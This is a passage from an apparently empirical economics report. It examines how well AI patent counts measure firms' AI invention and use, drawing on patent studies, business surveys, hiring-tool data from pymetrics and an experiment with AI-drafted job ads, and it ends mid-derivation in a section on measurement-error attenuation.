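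The premium was statistically significant only among the quarter of firms with the most patents. The study's "non-IT" sample excludes only computer services companies. Makers of electronics and electrical equipment hold 36 percent of the AI patents in the sample, and makers of machinery and computers hold another 21 percent. The results apply mainly to large manufacturers with long experience of invention.

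A share price reflects only the profits investors expect the patent's owner to make, so these estimates leave out whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay.

### Producing AI and adopting it

Ahmadi, Kecskés and colleagues (2023), in *Does Corporate Production of AI Innovation Create Value?*, tried to separate the effects of producing AI from those of adopting it. They studied listed American firms over three decades and concluded that producing AI makes a firm less risky.

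Firms that expect a good future may also invest more in AI, so a simple comparison could mistake the cause for the effect. The team therefore used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much AI a firm patents but should affect its results in no other way. They built it from two parts. The first is the firm's research spending as predicted from federal and state tax credits where its inventors work. The second is how exposed the firm's industry and its customers' industries are to AI, judging by the occupations those industries employed around 1990. A tax credit makes all research cheaper, but it should lead to more AI patents in industries where AI has more uses.

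By this method, 10 percent more AI patents reduced the volatility of a firm's return on assets by about 7 percent and that of its share price by about 2 percent, and the effects lasted at least five years. Return on assets itself rose by 0.7 percentage points in the first year, but the gain was no longer significant in the second. Without the instrument, the simple count of AI patents, which most researchers use, had no significant relationship with either the level or the volatility of profits.

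Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether AI patents were only reflecting AI adoption by adding to their analysis the two adoption measures that Babina and colleagues had built from résumés and job postings. Each had a correlation of about 0.3 with AI patents, so it accounted for only about 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the variation in them. The estimated effects of AI patents hardly changed after the measures were added.

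Ahmadi and colleagues also found that 10 percent more AI patents lowered a firm's market beta by about 0.035, and they compared this with Babina and colleagues' finding that adopting AI raised beta. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the whole stock market. A share with a beta of 1 tends to move in step with the market, and one with a beta of 0.5 tends to move half as much. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that a firm with its own patented technology can keep competitors from using it and can respond better when conditions change. Firms that adopt the same tools and data as everyone else may run into trouble at the same time.

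This separation is imperfect because the résumé data begin in 2005, and the team filled in earlier years by drawing a straight line for each firm from zero in 1990 to its first recorded value. A tax credit could also have led exposed firms to buy more AI, and such rough data may not fully remove that effect. The findings on risk held up in all of the team's stricter checks, but the small gain in profit disappeared in some. Still, AI patents would be a poor proxy for adoption in a study of market risk, since the two appear to move that risk in opposite directions.

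### Capable developers with few patents

All of these studies begin with firms that patent, but some of the best-known AI developers barely do. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) counts AI patent applications filed in the United States in 2025.

| Company | US applications for AI patents, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| IBM | 460 |
| Nvidia | 401 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
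| Anthropic | 7 |
| DeepSeek | None found |
| xAI | None found |

Samsung filed about 25 times as many patent applications as OpenAI and 97 times as many as Anthropic, but it is implausible that Samsung does 97 times as much AI work as Anthropic. DeepSeek and xAI have AI patent stocks of zero, the same as the imaginary quarry operator that neither invents nor uses AI.

These counts are missing some 2025 applications because of the publication delay, but a few more months of applications could not close gaps this wide.

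In its 2026 update on generative AI patents, WIPO puts OpenAI's worldwide total at 35 as of late 2025 and suggests that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. WIPO infers this from the size and content of the portfolio. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 provides separate evidence of secrecy, because the company withheld the model's size, training data and training method from it, citing competition as one reason.

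DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes papers about its methods and lets anyone download its models, so secrecy does not explain its patent count. Publishing an invention generally stops other people from patenting it later, and in many countries it stops the inventor too. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, objects to patents more generally and once told the television host Jay Leno that "patents are for the weak". Firms with similar patent counts can therefore have quite different patent policies.

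Patenting policies also change. IFI CLAIMS had found fewer than five OpenAI patents about two years earlier. A regression that tracks OpenAI over time would count the increase since then as a surge in AI capability, even though the company had released ChatGPT before most of those filings.

### Why some inventions never become patents

Economists call the share of inventions that a firm tries to patent its propensity to patent. Suppose two laboratories each make 100 AI inventions, and one applies for patents on 60 of them while the other applies for three. The first will appear to be 20 times as inventive. If K is the number of inventions a firm makes and a is its propensity to patent, its patent count P is

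P = a × K

or, in logarithms,

log P = log a + log K

In Griliches's equations, a, the propensity to patent, is the same for every firm. If a differs between firms but stays constant within each one, firm fixed effects remove log a, and the regression compares changes in inventions. But if a firm doubles its propensity, log P rises by 0.69, just as it would if the firm had made twice as many inventions. If a is zero, as it seems to be at DeepSeek, the patent count is zero however much the firm invents.

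The best-known evidence on firms' propensity to patent comes from a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories, which Cohen, Nelson and Walsh reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). The laboratories reported that secrecy had effectively protected about half of their new products and half of their new processes, while patents had effectively protected about a third of new products and less than a quarter of new processes. Their reasons for not patenting included the information that a patent gives away and how easily competitors can design around it.

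The survey is old and covers only manufacturing, but the difference between products and processes matters for AI. Ahmadi and colleagues report that about half of the claims in AI patents describe processes, compared with 30 percent in other patents. If firms still prefer to keep processes secret, they may never apply for patents on much of their AI work, particularly work on their own operations.

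A firm's decision to patent also depends on how easily competitors can study the invention. Anyone can buy a phone and study how its camera sharpens a face, so a phone maker gains little from secrecy and can check whether other phones copy its method. A model that runs on its developer's own servers is harder to study because customers see only its answers. If the developer patented a training method, it would have to describe the method to competitors without being able to tell whether they were using it. This may partly explain why device and chip makers file so many more patent applications than AI laboratories.

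Patent examination also often takes two years or more, and by then AI developers may have moved on to another method. The patent would still give its owner a legal right, but perhaps over something nobody wants to copy. A small company may therefore be making a sensible choice if it spends its engineers' time on the next model instead of on patent applications.

The law also limits what firms can patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. The court held that a patent must describe an improvement to the learning method itself, not just apply generic machine learning to a new kind of data. This rule is most likely to affect firms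 that adapt standard AI to their own business. A retailer's engineers could spend years fitting existing models to its warehouses and produce little that the firm could patent.

Researchers can reduce some of these differences by comparing firms only within the same country, industry and year. This removes the effect of legal changes that apply to every firm, and much of the gap between phone makers and software companies. Direct competitors can still differ widely, as Google and OpenAI do in their numbers of patents.

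### Large stocks that overstate a firm's AI work

A firm can also have many AI patents but do little AI work. *Beyond Patent Ownership* (Gorrin and Mullen, 2025) cites research showing that firms often file patents to block competitors, discourage lawsuits, or have something to trade in negotiations. It also cites an estimate that only around 40 percent of patents end up in commercial products. Ahmadi and colleagues add that filing is cheap compared with research, so a firm may patent a minor idea in case it proves useful, or to keep its inventors motivated.

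A firm can file AI patents for strategic reasons and still be capable of developing AI. OpenAI, for example, has pledged to use its patents only defensively, and it is clearly able to develop AI. But defensive filing makes patent stocks a less reliable measure of AI work, because it depends on how likely a firm is to be sued and how much it could lose. Both tend to grow with the firm's sales, so a large company may build up AI patents faster than it expands its AI work.

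SoftBank, the Japanese investment and telecommunications group, is now the largest owner of generative AI patents by WIPO's count, and it filed virtually all of them in 2023. It had 2,985 patent families published from 2014 to 2025, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 1,083. A patent family is a group of applications for the same invention in different countries. WIPO connects SoftBank's filings to its heavy investment in AI, including computing centers in Japan. But it is hard to believe that SoftBank produced almost three times as much generative AI invention in one year as Alphabet did in more than ten. With 15 percent annual depreciation, those filings alone would still count as about 2,157 new ones in 2025.

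A firm can also buy patents. According to Gorrin and Mullen, about 4 percent of patents get a new owner each year. At that rate, if every patent were equally likely to be sold, nearly a fifth would change hands within five years. Researchers who want to measure invention can assign each patent to its first owner instead of its current one, although this leaves out any engineers who moved with the patents.

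Patent stocks are hardest to interpret in China, where local governments have paid firms to patent and officials have set targets for the number of patents. If a city pays more for a patent than it costs to file one, a firm gains from filing even when the invention is useless. In January 2021, China's patent office told local governments to stop paying for applications by that June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. A study that covers years before and after these changes may therefore measure the effect of the payments as well as changes in AI work.

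Alderucci and colleagues are skeptical of Chinese patent counts. They argue that China's patent office grants patents for inventions too minor to earn one elsewhere, and they note that one ranking of leading AI patent owners included State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, which is not known internationally for AI. WIPO's figures partly support this view. In 2025 only about 9 percent of generative AI patent families worldwide covered more than one country or region, which WIPO attributes partly to Chinese applicants, who file mostly at home. Firms usually pay for protection abroad only when they think an invention is valuable. But State Grid may have little reason to patent abroad, and an electricity company could do a lot of useful AI work, such as fault detection, without becoming known for it.

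Fang and colleagues answer the critics with their stock market estimates, in which AI patents are worth more than other Chinese patents. They argue that investors would pay little attention to AI patents if Chinese firms filed them only to collect subsidies. They also report that private Chinese firms cite AI patents from state-owned companies and research institutions slightly more than those from other private firms (0.53 versus 0.47).

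This evidence makes it unlikely that all Chinese AI patents are worthless, but it doesn't rule out a large number of poor ones. The premium is measured against other Chinese patents, which may have been inflated in the same way. Investors might also welcome a patent because it helps a firm qualify for government money. The estimates cover only listed firms. The citation figures may also partly reflect how many patents each group holds. If state-owned companies and universities together own more than half of the relevant patents, a private firm citing patents at random would produce a similar result.

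### How far weighting helps

Weighting each patent by its citations or its estimated market value reduces the influence of poor patents. Suppose one firm has 200 AI patents with an average weight of 0.1, while another has 15 with an average weight of 2. The first firm has far more patents, but its weighted stock is 20 and the second firm's is 30. Studies of patent value suggest that these weights reflect real differences between patents. Ahmadi and colleagues found that more valuable AI patents had stronger effects on risk, profit and share returns. In *The Value of AI Innovations in Non IT Firms*, a larger value-weighted stock was associated with higher profit margins and a larger market share over the following years.

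Value weights introduce a new problem, however, because they depend on firm size. If a share price rises by 0.1 percent after a grant, a company worth $1 trillion gains $1 billion in value, while a company worth $1 billion gains $1 million. Even if the two patents were equally good, the first could receive a weight a thousand times as large. A value-weighted stock can therefore partly measure how big a firm already is, and researchers who use one to explain growth or profits need to control carefully for size. The method also requires a share price, so it can't value patents that a company receives before it is listed.

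Counting only patent families that cover several countries is simpler and works for private firms too. But many applicants file at home first and add other countries later, so this filter makes firms with recent inventions look weaker than they are.

All of these adjustments give some patents more weight than others. They can reduce the stock of a firm that has padded its portfolio with minor inventions, but they can't add inventions that a firm kept secret or published freely, so DeepSeek's stock would be zero with any set of weights.

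## How many firms use AI, in hiring and elsewhere, without having invented it?

Few companies invent AI without holding patents on it, as DeepSeek does. Most firms that use AI but have no AI patents got the AI from someone else. Business surveys give a rough idea of how many such firms there are. Their estimates of AI use in the United States range from 5 percent in 2021 to 78 percent in late 2025, and growth explains only part of the difference.

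### Users, researchers and patent holders

The US government's Annual Business Survey covers both AI research and AI use. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector* reports that 1 percent of American companies performed or paid for AI research in 2021, while 5 percent used AI at least "a little". The same agency's *Companies with intellectual property protection methods, by industry* puts the share of companies with utility patents, the ordinary kind that covers how an invention works, at 1.6 percent.

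The survey represents about 4.9 million companies, so these shares come to roughly 244,000 AI users, 49,000 companies involved in AI research and 78,000 patent holders. Alderucci and colleagues found only 2,600 firms with an AI patent in 2018. Even if that number had doubled by 2021 and all of those firms used AI, they would have made up about 2 percent of AI users.

Firms that patent AI are much larger than average, so they account for a larger share of the economy than of firms. But the averages that Alderucci and colleagues reported imply that the 2,600 firms employed about 1.7 million people, under 2 percent of the workers in all the firms they counted.

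Most research on patent stocks covers large companies, where both patents and AI are more common. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 45 percent of companies with 10,000 to 24,999 employees used AI and 36 percent had utility patents. Even if every patent holder used AI, at least 9 percent of these companies, or a fifth of the AI users, used it without a patent.

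| Employees | Used AI, 2021 | Had utility patents, 2021 | Lowest possible share of AI users without patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 5% | 1.6% | 68% |
| 10,000 to 24,999 | 45% | 35.9% | 20% |
| 25,000 or more | 44% | 34.7% | 21% |

The true shares are probably well above these minimums. If patents and AI use were unrelated among companies with 10,000 to 24,999 employees, 64 percent of the AI users would have had no patents. These figures also count patents of every kind, and many patent holders have none on AI.

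The gap between patenting and use varies by industry. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics of Patenting Firms (BDS-PF)*, about 3 percent of firms in the information sector, which includes software and media, had a recent patent in 2022, compared with 0.18 percent in retail. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 39.7 percent of information businesses and about 14 percent of retailers were using AI in spring 2026. Information firms were thus about 17 times as likely as retailers to have a recent patent, but less than three times as likely to use AI.

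### Making AI or buying it

The Annual Business Survey also gives a rough idea of how many users make their own AI. If 1 percent of companies did AI research and 5 percent used AI, at most about one user in five did such research, or one in three with the largest possible rounding error. The rest bought their AI, downloaded it, got it as part of other software, or assembled it from existing parts without doing anything they would call research.

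The proportion of AI users that could also have been AI researchers was higher in industries that produce software. Among software publishers, 21 percent did AI research and 33 percent used AI, so up to 64 percent of users could have been researchers too. In data processing and hosting, 13 percent did AI research and 25 percent used AI, so the maximum was about half. An AI patent stock is therefore more likely to track AI use in these industries than in a typical one.

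AI research is also concentrated in large companies. Among companies with at least ten employees that performed or paid for AI research, 12 percent had 250 employees or more, but these accounted for 89 percent of the research by value. A small firm that reports AI research may have one engineer adapting a free model.

How firms use AI also suggests where they get it. The NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) summarizes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The most common use was generating text with large language models, which 41 percent of firms did. Very few companies can afford to build a leading language model from scratch, so nearly all of these firms must be using a model that someone else built.

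A firm can both make and buy AI. A bank might buy access to a language model, write its own software to connect the model to its records, and patent the connection. Its AI patent stock would then rise because it had bought AI. A firm can also make AI for its products but buy it for its offices, which may be one reason Ahmadi and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between AI patents and measures of adoption.

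### Why one survey finds 18 percent and another 78

The Census Bureau asks American businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and it added a longer set of AI questions in November 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 117,000 responses to those questions and finds that 18 percent of firms had used AI in at least one business function in the previous two weeks. Of those firms, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions.

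The executive survey took place at about the same time, but found that 69 percent of firms in the four countries used AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States.

These surveys count firms differently. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 1 percent of firms use AI, but about half of all employees work at a firm that does. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, explains that the American figure of 78 percent is weighted by employment, while the Census figure of 18 percent counts every firm equally. The choice matters because 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ 56 percent of workers.

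Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the largest reason for the gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives an employment-weighted Census figure of only 32 percent. Weighting therefore explains about 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two American estimates, and most of the gap must have another cause.

| Who answered | What the figure measures | US result |
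|---|---|---|
| Businesses, up to October 2025 | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 10% |
| Businesses, from November 2025 | Firms using AI in any function | 18% |
| The same businesses | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers, November 2025 | Workers using generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Executives, from November 2025 | Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

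Perhaps the respondents have different ideas of what counts as use. Allen suggests that businesses accustomed to the older Census question, which was about production, may still leave out minor uses. An executive might answer yes because a few people in marketing use a chatbot. Executives may also know more about what goes on across the company, or feel pressure to report using AI as a sign of efficiency. About 10 to 11 percent of Census respondents said they did not know.

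Some AI use also happens without the firm's involvement. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, while 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. So in at least 5 percent of firms, workers used AI although the firm did not report using it in any function. Only about 10 percent of the businesses that the Census Bureau contacted for the AI supplement responded. If AI users were more or less willing than others to answer, the estimate could be too high or too low.

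The Census figure of 18 percent is a better estimate of the share of businesses that use AI, while the executive survey's 78 percent is closer to an upper limit on the share of people who work somewhere that uses it at all.

### A change of question in November 2025

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the share answering yes jumped from about 10 percent to 17 percent almost at once. A factory that used AI to sort job applications but not to make anything could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

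The jump varied by industry. Among the five industries Allen compared, measured use rose by 159 percent in manufacturing, from about 5 to 12 percent of firms, but by only 47 percent in professional services such as law and engineering. The old question therefore missed a lot of AI use in manufacturing, which researchers often study with patent data because manufacturers hold many patents. Anyone who follows the same firms from before November 2025 to after it will also find many new "adopters" that answered differently without changing their use of AI.

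The Census Bureau's new question may still miss some AI use. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied that relationship to the 7 percent of American firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025, and estimated that 34 percent used it for any purpose. That is twice the share the Census Bureau found with its new question, perhaps because a list reminds people of AI they would otherwise forget. The estimate also assumes that American firms divide their AI use between production and other work much as European firms do.

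Use has since grown slowly by the Census measure, reaching 19.8 percent in the period ending in early May 2026. TechInformed, a trade publication, cites a US government paper that gives a figure of just over 21 percent for the second quarter.

None of these figures is specific to hiring. The AI supplement covered 15 business functions, including human resources. The most common were sales and marketing (52 percent of AI users), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Human resources was not among the top three, so at most 41 percent of AI users, or about 7 percent of all firms, used AI there. Human resources also includes work such as payroll and training, so the share using AI to hire was probably lower. But many small firms hire nobody in a typical year, and the share of job applications that AI handles could be far higher.

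### What AI does in hiring, and who makes it

AI can help an employer at almost every stage of hiring. A language model can draft the job advertisement. Sourcing tools search online profiles for suitable people who have not applied. Screening software removes applications that do not meet the employer's criteria, and ranking software ranks the rest. Assessment tools score applicants on tests, games or recorded interviews. In most cases a recruiter or manager still decides whom to hire, but often sees only the applicants the software has not removed.

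Employers usually run these steps inside larger systems. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and the consulting company Accenture, describes two kinds. An applicant tracking system follows each application from one stage to the next. A recruitment management system helps recruiters advertise jobs, find candidates, score them and schedule interviews. An employer could start using AI simply because the supplier of its existing system added a ranking feature.

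A few suppliers serve a large part of this market. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) cite figures from May 2023 that over 60 percent of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments. It makes sense for most employers to buy such tools, because sorting applications is similar work at a bank and a warehouse company, and a vendor can spread the cost of development over hundreds of customers.

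### Do 90 percent of employers screen applicants with AI?

Bommasani and colleagues open their paper by stating that over 90 percent of American employers rely on hiring algorithms to screen or rank applicants. In the team's summary for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), this becomes 90 percent of employers using "AI screening tools". If that were true, almost every firm without AI patents would be using AI in hiring, and the Census result, which implies a figure of at most 7 percent, would be badly wrong.

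The paper's source for the claim is *Hidden Workers*. In January and February 2020, Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, all at companies with at least 50 employees. They found that 63 percent of the companies used a recruitment management system. They also reported that over 90 percent of employers used their system to filter or rank candidates at the start of hiring (94 percent for mid-skill jobs and 92 percent for high-skill jobs). These higher figures can only describe the employers that had a system.

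About 59 percent of the surveyed companies filtered candidates by software (63 percent times 94 percent). In the United States, where 75 percent had a system, the share would be about 70 percent if American users filtered candidates as often as the others did. The survey left out companies with fewer than 50 employees. By Allen's figures, companies with at least 50 employees are only 5 percent of American firms but employ 73 percent of the workers. If 70 percent of these larger companies filtered candidates by software, those that did would make up about 3.5 percent of all American firms and employ roughly half of all workers. The 70 percent figure may be too high for companies with just over 50 employees, because the survey included many very large ones.

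Not all screening software is AI. Fuller and colleagues describe the newer systems as powered by AI, but many of the filters in their survey are simple rules. For example, 48 percent of the employers that used a system to rank or filter candidates for mid-level jobs filtered out people with an employment gap of more than six months, which a program can check by comparing two dates.

*Hidden Workers* surveyed companies with at least 50 employees in three countries in early 2020. Over 90 percent of those with a recruitment management system used it to filter or rank candidates. AI screening may well be more common now, since the survey took place almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, but *Hidden Workers* cannot show by how much.

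### One vendor's algorithms at 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues have much better evidence on how employers use AI they have bought. They obtained records from pymetrics, an American vendor, covering about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The 156 employers, from 11 industries including finance, manufacturing and warehousing, all used algorithms that pymetrics had built.

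Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics has at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that job play the same games. It then trains the model to distinguish their results from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. It recommended about 58 percent of applicants per position on average. With about 2,400 applications for each position, the employer was unlikely to look at applicants who weren't recommended.

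The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees would play the games. That takes some knowledge of the job but no ability to develop AI, so a firm's skill at inventing AI would be a poor guide to how well its hiring model worked.

The employers' patent stocks would not have reflected any of this, because patents on a vendor's software count only toward the vendor's stock. Signing up with pymetrics in 2019, for example, would not have changed an employer's AI patent stock.

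The vendor did hold some patents. *Pymetrics Patents*, a page by the patent research company GreyB, lists four granted by the US patent office. One of them, *Systems and methods for data-driven identification of talent* (Polli and Yoo, 2022), describes a system to help companies recruit employees. Polli and Yoo applied for the patent in November 2017 and received it in November 2022, a month before the hiring data end. A count of granted patents would have left it out for almost the whole period in which the employers were using the vendor's algorithms.

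A researcher might not count the patent as an AI patent. Its classification codes are for office administration and for teaching and testing equipment, as are most of the codes on an earlier patent with the same title, Polli and Yoo (2021). A search that relied on AI codes would probably miss both, though a keyword search or a trained classifier might find them. So a patent search could find four patents at one small company, or none, even though 156 employers were using AI in hiring.

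Some employers that bought from pymetrics also invented AI. The investor Workday Ventures' page *pymetrics* lists Unilever, Accenture and LinkedIn among the vendor's clients. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which had a large AI patent stock, but the vendor's tool did not come from Microsoft's inventors. A researcher who saw both the patents and LinkedIn's use of the tool might still take them as a sign that the stock is a good proxy.

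### What happens when many employers buy the same AI

A vendor's tool can also affect hiring differently from one that a single employer builds for itself. In the pymetrics data, 10 percent of people who applied for four positions were recommended for none of them. If the rejection rate for every position had been the average, 42 percent, and each decision had been independent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Bommasani and colleagues made a more precise calculation using each position's own rejection rate, and also found that people were rejected for every position they applied for more often than chance would predict.

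The decisions might be related for several reasons. The vendor stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in several applications. Different employers sometimes used exactly the same model, although few people applied to two such employers. Some applicants may also have been poorly suited to all the jobs they applied for, and the team had no independent measure of how good they were.

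For comparison, the team examined an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as chance would predict. The team suggests from this that the pattern may come from relying on one vendor. But the fictitious applications were about equally appealing by design, so there were no weaker applicants for employers to reject consistently. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the pattern is due to the shared vendor.

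The effects of a bought tool can also vary by job. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, they found statistically significant ratios below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6 percent of them. A variable that records only whether an employer uses AI in hiring would not capture this variation.

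The data are also of limited use for studying how AI affects employers, because they show which applicants pymetrics recommended but not what the employers then did or how well the people they hired performed.

### Advertisements that AI drafts

Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, followed employers through to a hire, using an experiment on an online marketplace for remote work such as programming and copy editing. The site offered randomly chosen new employers a first draft of their job advertisement, written by a language model. Employers who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and could then edit the draft or post it unchanged.

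*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the experiment included 181,962 employers who joined the site in June and July 2023. About 75 percent of those who received the offer accepted it. Because the site chose at random who would receive it, later differences between the two groups should be due to the offer and not to employers' existing interest in AI. Studies of patent stocks cannot rule out such existing differences between firms as easily.

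Employers who received the offer were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time writing. But they did not make more hires, because each advertisement was 15 percent less likely to lead to one, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*. The two effects almost exactly cancel (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01).

Wiles and Horton give two explanations. Some of the additional advertisements came from employers who weren't serious about hiring and would otherwise have given up before finishing the text. The advertisements were also more generic, so they did less to attract people with the right skills. A long, detailed advertisement had been a sign that the employer was serious, but with AI anyone could produce one in a minute. Job seekers spent time applying for jobs that nobody would get, and Wiles and Horton estimate their loss per advertisement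 at six times the employers' saving.

These employers were new to the site and often wanted someone for a short project, so the results may not apply to a large company with a personnel department. The tool used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was far weaker than the models of 2026. A newer model might prompt the employer to list the skills the job needs before writing anything.

Here too, the employers' AI patent stocks would not have changed, because OpenAI made the language model, the marketplace built it into its site, and the employers only had to click a button to use it.

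A company that built its own drafting tool might get different results. It could train the tool on its past advertisements and on who was hired through them, so that new advertisements include the details that attracted good applicants. Neither Wiles and Horton nor Bommasani and colleagues compared bought tools with in-house ones, so the size of any difference is unclear. Firms that patent AI are more likely to build their own tools, so results from them may not apply to the much larger number of firms that buy them.

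The experiment also matters for research that uses job advertisements to measure which workers firms want, as Chen and colleagues do. The employers who received the offer posted more advertisements and worded them differently, but did not hire more people. If a firm starts drafting its advertisements with AI, the skills it lists could change even though the jobs are the same.

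## When does the mismatch pull an estimated effect toward zero?

If many firms use AI without patenting it, a patent stock is a noisy measure of which firms use AI. This noise is sure to shrink the estimated effect of AI toward zero, which is known as attenuation, only if the errors meet certain conditions. Economists often assume that attenuation occurs and conclude that the true effect is at least as large as the estimate. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls attenuation the "iron law of econometrics".

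### How random errors flatten a slope

In a hypothetical example with four firms, each unit of AI capability adds one hire per recruiter a year. Capability is on the same scale as patents, so a patent stock without errors would equal the firm's capability. Each firm's stock is instead either 5 too low or 5 too high.

| Firm | True capability | Error | Patent stock | Hires per recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
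| A | 10 | −5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 10 | +5 | 15 | 10 |
| C | 20 | −5 | 15 | 20 |
| D | 20 | +5 | 25 | 20 |

Firms A and D are 20 patents apart but only 10 hires apart, and the line that best fits all four firms rises by 0.5 hires per patent, half the true effect. Firms with very high stocks tend to have positive errors and firms with very low stocks tend to have negative ones, so the gaps between stocks are larger than the real differences between firms.

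In general, let x* be the true quantity, u the error and x = x* + u the recorded stock. The outcome is

y = a + b x* + e

where b is the true effect and e stands for everything else that affects the outcome. A regression of y on x estimates the slope as Cov(x, y) / Var(x). The variance, Var, measures how widely something varies across firms, and the covariance, Cov, measures how closely two things rise and fall together. Substituting for x and y gives

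Cov(x, y) = b Var(x*) + b Cov(u, x*) + Cov(u, e) + Cov(x*, e)

If the error is unrelated to the true quantity and to everything in e, the two middle terms are zero. The last term is zero if true AI is also unrelated to everything in e, which is the usual requirement for any regression and has nothing to do with measurement. As the number of firms grows, the estimated slope then approaches

b × Var(x*) / (Var(x*) + Var(u))

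The fraction is the reliability ratio, the share of the recorded variance that comes from the true quantity. In the table, the true quantity and the error each have a variance of 25, so the ratio is 0.5. Adding more firms makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias toward zero.

Errors in the outcome do much less harm. Hausman notes that if firms misreport their hires at random, the slope is still right on average but less precise.

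The reliability ratio depends on what the stock is supposed to measure. The same stock could have a ratio of 0.9 as a measure of patented invention and close to zero as a measure of AI use in hiring. The ratio also depends on which firms are in the study. Direct competitors may differ little in true capability while their patent counts contain as much error as other firms' counts, so the ratio is lower among them than in the whole economy.

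Patents and AI use aren't measured in the same unit, so it often makes more sense to ask how much the outcome changes with a typical difference between firms (one standard deviation). Measurement error multiplies this effect by the square root of the reliability ratio, which equals the correlation between the measure and the truth. Ahmadi and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between AI patents and measures of AI adoption. If those measures were exactly right, a study that used patents in place of adoption would find about 30 percent of the true effect per standard deviation. But the adoption measures also contain errors, so the correlation between patents and true adoption may be somewhat higher than 0.3.

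### What the formula requires of AI patents

According to *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001), most discussions of measurement error rely on the classical assumption. It requires errors in a variable to be unrelated to its true value, to the true values of the other variables in the regression, and to any errors in measuring those other variables.

For AI patents, this means the stock must not systematically understate the capability of highly capable firms or overstate that of weak ones. It probably does both. A stock can't fall below zero, so any error at a firm with no AI capability must be upward. At a firm such as DeepSeek, which has built leading models without patenting them, the error is large and downward.

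The errors must also be unrelated to everything else that affects the outcome. A study of hiring could fail this condition because a firm with plenty of cash may file more patents than its AI work would justify, and cash also lets it hire more recruiters or offer higher pay.

The assumption that the error is unrelated to other variables is also doubtful. If large companies file more defensive patents than small ones with the same AI capability, the error is related to company size, which nearly every study controls for.

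Errors in the patent office's AI dataset are likely to cause some attenuation, but not necessarily in every analysis. Fang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the errors introduce "substantial attenuation bias" into any economic analysis of innovation at the level of firms. That would follow if the errors fell on firms at random, but false flags tend to increase with a firm's total patents.

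Even when people report something as simple as their pay, the errors don't meet the classical conditions. Bound and Krueger compared earnings reported in a US survey with payroll tax records over two years. Low earners tended to overstate their pay and high earners to understate it, so the errors were negatively related to true earnings. People who misreported in one year also tended to misreport in the same direction the next.

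The formula fits best when similar firms differ only in their propensity to patent, which adds an error to the logarithm of their patent counts. Suppose half the firms in an industry apply for patents on 60 percent of their AI inventions and half on 3 percent, regardless of how much they invent. The variance of the error is then about 2.2. If the logarithm of the number of inventions has the same variance, the reliability ratio is 0.5. The estimated effect would be half the true effect, even with a perfect classifier and no strategic filing.

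### Why controls can make it worse

Researchers add controls to compare similar firms, but similar firms also differ less in their true AI capability. Suppose an AI patent stock has a variance of 100, of which 70 comes from true capability and 30 from error, so the reliability ratio is 0.7. Now suppose that firm size and research spending together explain half of the variance. If they are unrelated to the error, as the formula assumes, all 50 units they explain come from true capability. That leaves 20 units of true variation and 30 of error, and the ratio falls to 0.4.

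With L for the original ratio and R² for the share of the stock's variance that the controls explain, the new ratio is

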